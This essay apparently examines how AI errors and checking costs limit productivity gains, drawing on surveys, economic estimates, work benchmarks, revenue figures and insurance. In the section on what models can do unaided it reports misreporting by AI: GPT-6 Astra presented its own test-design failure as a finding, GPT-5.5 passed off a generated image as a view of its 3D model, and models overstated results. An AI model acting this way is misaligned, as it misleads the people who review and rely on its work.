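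Faster drafting does not shorten checking, so checking limits how much time AI can save. Experiments impose the same kind of limit in a laboratory. Suppose a project takes 16 hours of desk work (reading, analysis and writing) and 24 hours of experiments. If AI halves the desk work, the project takes 32 hours instead of 40, and the laboratory can complete 25% more projects. Even if AI did all the desk work instantly and perfectly, the laboratory could complete only 67% more.

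Scientists seem to accept many answers without comment. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. The answers to the other two thirds could include good ones, bad ones that the scientists discarded and ones they checked elsewhere, so the study doesn't measure how many errors the scientists missed.

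The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and the group was small, so the 19% is weak evidence about current models. The gap between belief and measurement is the more lasting result, and a good reason for a firm to time some tasks before calculating its savings.

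Surveys that ask about corrections find that they take up much of the time AI saves. In January 2026 the software company Workday reported that workers spent nearly 40% of the time they saved with AI correcting, rewriting and verifying its output. Both this figure and the scientists' seven hours come from companies that sell AI products, though Workday also promotes the idea that firms need better tools and training to avoid the rework.

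### When the cost falls on a colleague

The person who saves the time may not be the one who deals with the errors. In a 2025 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues used the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance a task needs. They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers, and 40% said they had received some in the past month. Recipients spent almost two hours dealing with each case.

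Recipients had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and people sent each other poor work before AI, so AI may not have caused all of this. But senders still have an incentive to skip checking, because they save time even when recipients lose it. In the starting example, someone who sends a draft without checking it saves 55 minutes, whether or not the draft is bad. If a bad draft takes up two hours of one recipient's time, the firm loses time overall when about 46% or more of the drafts are bad. If ten people receive each draft and each loses two hours to a bad one, that threshold falls to about 4.6%.

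A manager who measures only how quickly people produce documents will overestimate the benefit of using a model. It is better to also record recipients' corrections and queries, and to make the sender responsible for checking the draft, since the sender usually knows which parts a model wrote.

### How economists estimate exposure

Estimates for the whole economy usually begin with the share of work that models could speed up. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the best-known one. They used a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, such as cashing cheques for casino customers. Human raters and GPT-4 then gave each task or activity one of three main labels:

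- No exposure, if a language model would not at least halve the time the task takes, or would lower the quality of the result.
- Direct exposure, if a model alone could at least halve the time at the same quality.
- Exposure with added software, if a model alone could not do this but software built on it could, for example by searching a firm's documents.

About 15% of tasks were directly exposed. With added software, the share rose to 47% by human ratings and 56% by GPT-4's ratings. When tasks that needed added software were given half weight, about 80% of workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least 50% of their tasks exposed.

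The labels depend heavily on assumptions about reliability. The surveyor's task above would count as exposed because the time it takes falls from 60 minutes to 21.6. If the check took more than about 23 minutes, the total would exceed 30 minutes and the task would not count, even though the model would still draft the report in 5 minutes. A rater who ignores checking time will label too many tasks as exposed.

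The definition of equal quality also misses some errors. It counts a result as equally good if the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped, so a plausible false statement passes until somebody relies on it.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They expected factual errors and bias to keep models unreliable for various tasks, and expected specialised software and human involvement to address these problems. They wrote that the models' usefulness in law depends on whether lawyers can trust the output without checking the original documents. They warned that the need for human oversight is hard to predict. In one example, they counted prescribing allergy medicine as exposed with added software, even though a doctor must still make the final decision.

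Another weakness was that the raters, who were the researchers and annotators they hired, knew the models well but did not work in most of the occupations they rated. For direct exposure, people and GPT-4 gave the same label 81% of the time, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance because each labeled only about 15% of tasks as exposed. Agreement was considerably better when the measure included added software.

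The 15% and the 47% to 56% are therefore rough estimates of what is technically possible. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict whether or when firms would adopt the technology, and did not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

### Acemoglu's estimate and its critics

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used such exposure figures to estimate how much AI would add to the economy in ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the gain in productivity is the share of work affected multiplied by the average cost saving on that work. In rounded numbers, about 20% of work is exposed, firms will find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within ten years, and they will save about 15% of the cost:

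0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

Acemoglu then lowered the estimate because the experiments behind the cost savings involved fairly easy tasks, such as routine writing and customer support. In harder tasks, the right action depends on context and success has no clear measure, so a model has less to learn from and should save less. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl quote his final estimates as increases over the decade of at most 0.55% in total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) and at most 0.90% in GDP.

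In this calculation, errors and checking lower the saving on each task and make some exposed tasks unprofitable to automate. But the 23% comes from a study of computer vision that mainly considered the cost of building a system. That figure is a weak basis for predicting how many legal or accounting tasks will be worth automating with a language model that a firm can rent by the month.

In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reviewed the evidence, put different numbers into the same formula, and estimated that AI would add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a middle estimate of 0.68. Over ten years, the middle estimate would raise productivity by about 7%, more than ten times as much as Acemoglu's. The estimates differ mostly because they assume different values for how much work is exposed to AI, how much of it firms will automate and how much they will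 save.

Another criticism is that the formula leaves out AI's effect on discovery. Agrawal and colleagues contrast Acemoglu with Chad Jones, who has considered what would happen if AI replaced people in innovation and growth accelerated to perhaps 10% a year. Jones meant this as a thought experiment, not a forecast. The scientists' growing backlogs are a reason to doubt that the full effect would arrive quickly, because somebody still has to test the new ideas.

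### What models can do unaided

Tests on real work show that many tasks still need a person, although the number is falling. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published results for six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

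*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Every number in such a report could be accurate, so a reviewer who checked only the figures would miss the mistake.

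The November round included newer models but had the same outcome. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached contractor level when analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so it is doubtful that they can reliably judge whether a draft is ready.

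The models may still save Epoch time. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements may be quick to finish, or it may take longer to repair than to redo, and the score doesn't show which. But the gain is large once a model is reliable enough that its work needs no correction. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch dropped basic charts from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt, and that Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch is a small organisation with demanding and unusual work, so its results may not hold for an office that mostly processes standard forms.

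Success rates on freelance projects are lower but have risen quickly. When the Remote Labor Index began, the best system matched or beat the professional's work on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, with a limit of $150 of computing per project. At $150 per attempt, a client would on average pay about $950 and inspect more than six deliverables for each acceptable result.

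That inspection is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. Its overall pass rate matched that of human judges on the older models used to calibrate it, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a true view of its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A checker had to open the 3D model in the right software to discover this. The judge still ranked the AI systems in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them, but a firm that used such a judge to approve work would accept far too much unacceptable work.

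Models can also overstate what they have achieved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. After experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing, the best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's improvement. Owen and Bye warn in the article's subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

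Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work, argues that the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. His *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) describes the newest Claude model as often performing at expert level but still falling well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Epoch's findings and the legal benchmark described earlier largely support this view for the best models, whose failures in those tests mostly involved judgement and missing points. Hallucination is still a considerable problem for cheaper models, and for facts that a model has to recall without a source.

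### What revenue shows

Customers are spending heavily on these models despite their flaws. In November 2026 *Fortune* reported, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about 12 times that of a year earlier. At that rate, its annual sales would equal around 0.2% of US GDP, although its customers are all over the world.

Revenue is good evidence that errors do not prevent widespread use, because few firms would keep increasing their spending on a tool that took more time than it saved. It is weaker evidence of how much time firms save. Some customers are still experimenting, some may be counting drafts without counting the work of correcting them, and much of the spending is on programming, where automated tests make many errors easy to find. Anthropic's growth also slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company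 made an operating loss.

The figures suggest that errors do not confine language models to a few minor tasks. If buyers get back at least what they pay, Acemoglu's upper limit of 0.90% of GDP over ten years looks low. But payments to a developer are a cost to its customers, and national productivity rises only by what those customers gain beyond all their costs, including the cost of checking. It is reasonable to doubt both the most cautious estimate and the claim that rapid sales prove a rapid rise in productivity.

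### Refunds, damages and insurance

A firm that misses an error can lose money as well as time. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. An Australian government department had hired the firm to review a system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. An academic, Christopher Rudge, noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model, and the department said that the recommendations had not changed.

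Besides paying the refund, Deloitte had to find and replace the bad references, and newspapers around the world reported the story. A few hours spent looking up each reference would have revealed most of the errors. A firm tempted to skip this check to meet a deadline should weigh those hours against a public refund.

A firm may also owe damages to someone who relied on a false answer. In the bereavement fare case, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim the discount after travelling. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The sum was small for an airline, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of customers. Lawyers also face the court sanctions described earlier.

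Insurance can turn a rare, large loss into a predictable cost. Suppose one task in 10,000 leads to a claim of £500,000. The average cost is £50 per task, which a firm may be able to afford, but a small firm might not survive a single uninsured claim. The break-even calculation uses averages, so it understates how much such a firm should do to avoid the worst errors.

Some insurers have begun to exclude these losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, while professional liability policies cover bad advice. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion that also applies to professional liability. An exclusion applies only if the insurer adds it to the policy,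 so a firm should read its policy and ask the insurer in writing whether it covers advice that a model helped to draft.

Insurers have one reason to be cautious in that many customers use the same few models. If 10,000 insured firms each have a 0.1% chance of a claim in a given year and their errors are independent, about ten will claim in a typical year, and the insurer can plan for that. If a faulty update caused the same error everywhere, all 10,000 could claim at once. The average loss could be the same in both cases, but the insurer would need far more capital to cover the second.

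In 2025 other insurers, underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began to offer cover through a company called Armilla for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. An insurer needs to know a tool's normal error rate to price such a policy, so firms that measure their errors may find cover easier to buy.

### Work that errors block and work they make dearer

Errors add to the cost of using a model, but it can still save money if someone can find and correct them for less than the model saves. Using the model is uneconomic when checking takes as long as doing the work by hand, when a missed error costs more than the break-even amount, or when nobody can check the result. The table applies these conditions to some common tasks. Its last column is a judgement based on the calculations and evidence above, not a measured result.

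| Task | How someone can check it | Likely effect of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chart from a spreadsheet | Compare a few points with the data | Slightly dearer |
| Lease summary with links to clauses | Open the links, then go through a list of required terms | Dearer, but usually still worthwhile |
| Memo on an unfamiliar area of law | Read every authority and search for missing ones | Much dearer; the check may use up the saving |
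| Visit note when no recording exists | Compare it with the clinician's memory | Dearer, and blocked if the clinician has no time to read it |
| Break dates from 2,000 leases, with nobody opening them | Check a sample | Blocked where a wrong date is costly |
| Ranking of job applicants | Run a paired audit and monitor selection rates | Blocked without an audit; dearer with one |

Checking a sample is a poor safeguard against rare, expensive errors. If a model extracts break dates from 2,000 leases and gets 20 wrong, a random sample of 100 leases has about a 36% chance of containing none of the errors. A sample can show that the model is bad at the task but not that a particular date is right, so a person still has to open the lease before the client acts on it.

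The main cost of bias, unlike that of hallucination, is an audit that the firm pays for once per model and task. A 40-hour audit would add about 14 seconds per application for an employer with 10,000 applications and 48 minutes for one with 50. The small employer would do better to read the applications itself, or to use the model only for work such as arranging interviews. Local rules on automated hiring may require an audit in any case.

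Many blocked tasks contain parts that a model can still do. A model that can't be trusted to state a break date can still find the page of the lease that gives it, and a surveyor can read that page in a minute. The surveyor will usually notice at once if the page is wrong, but can't tell from a date alone whether it is correct.
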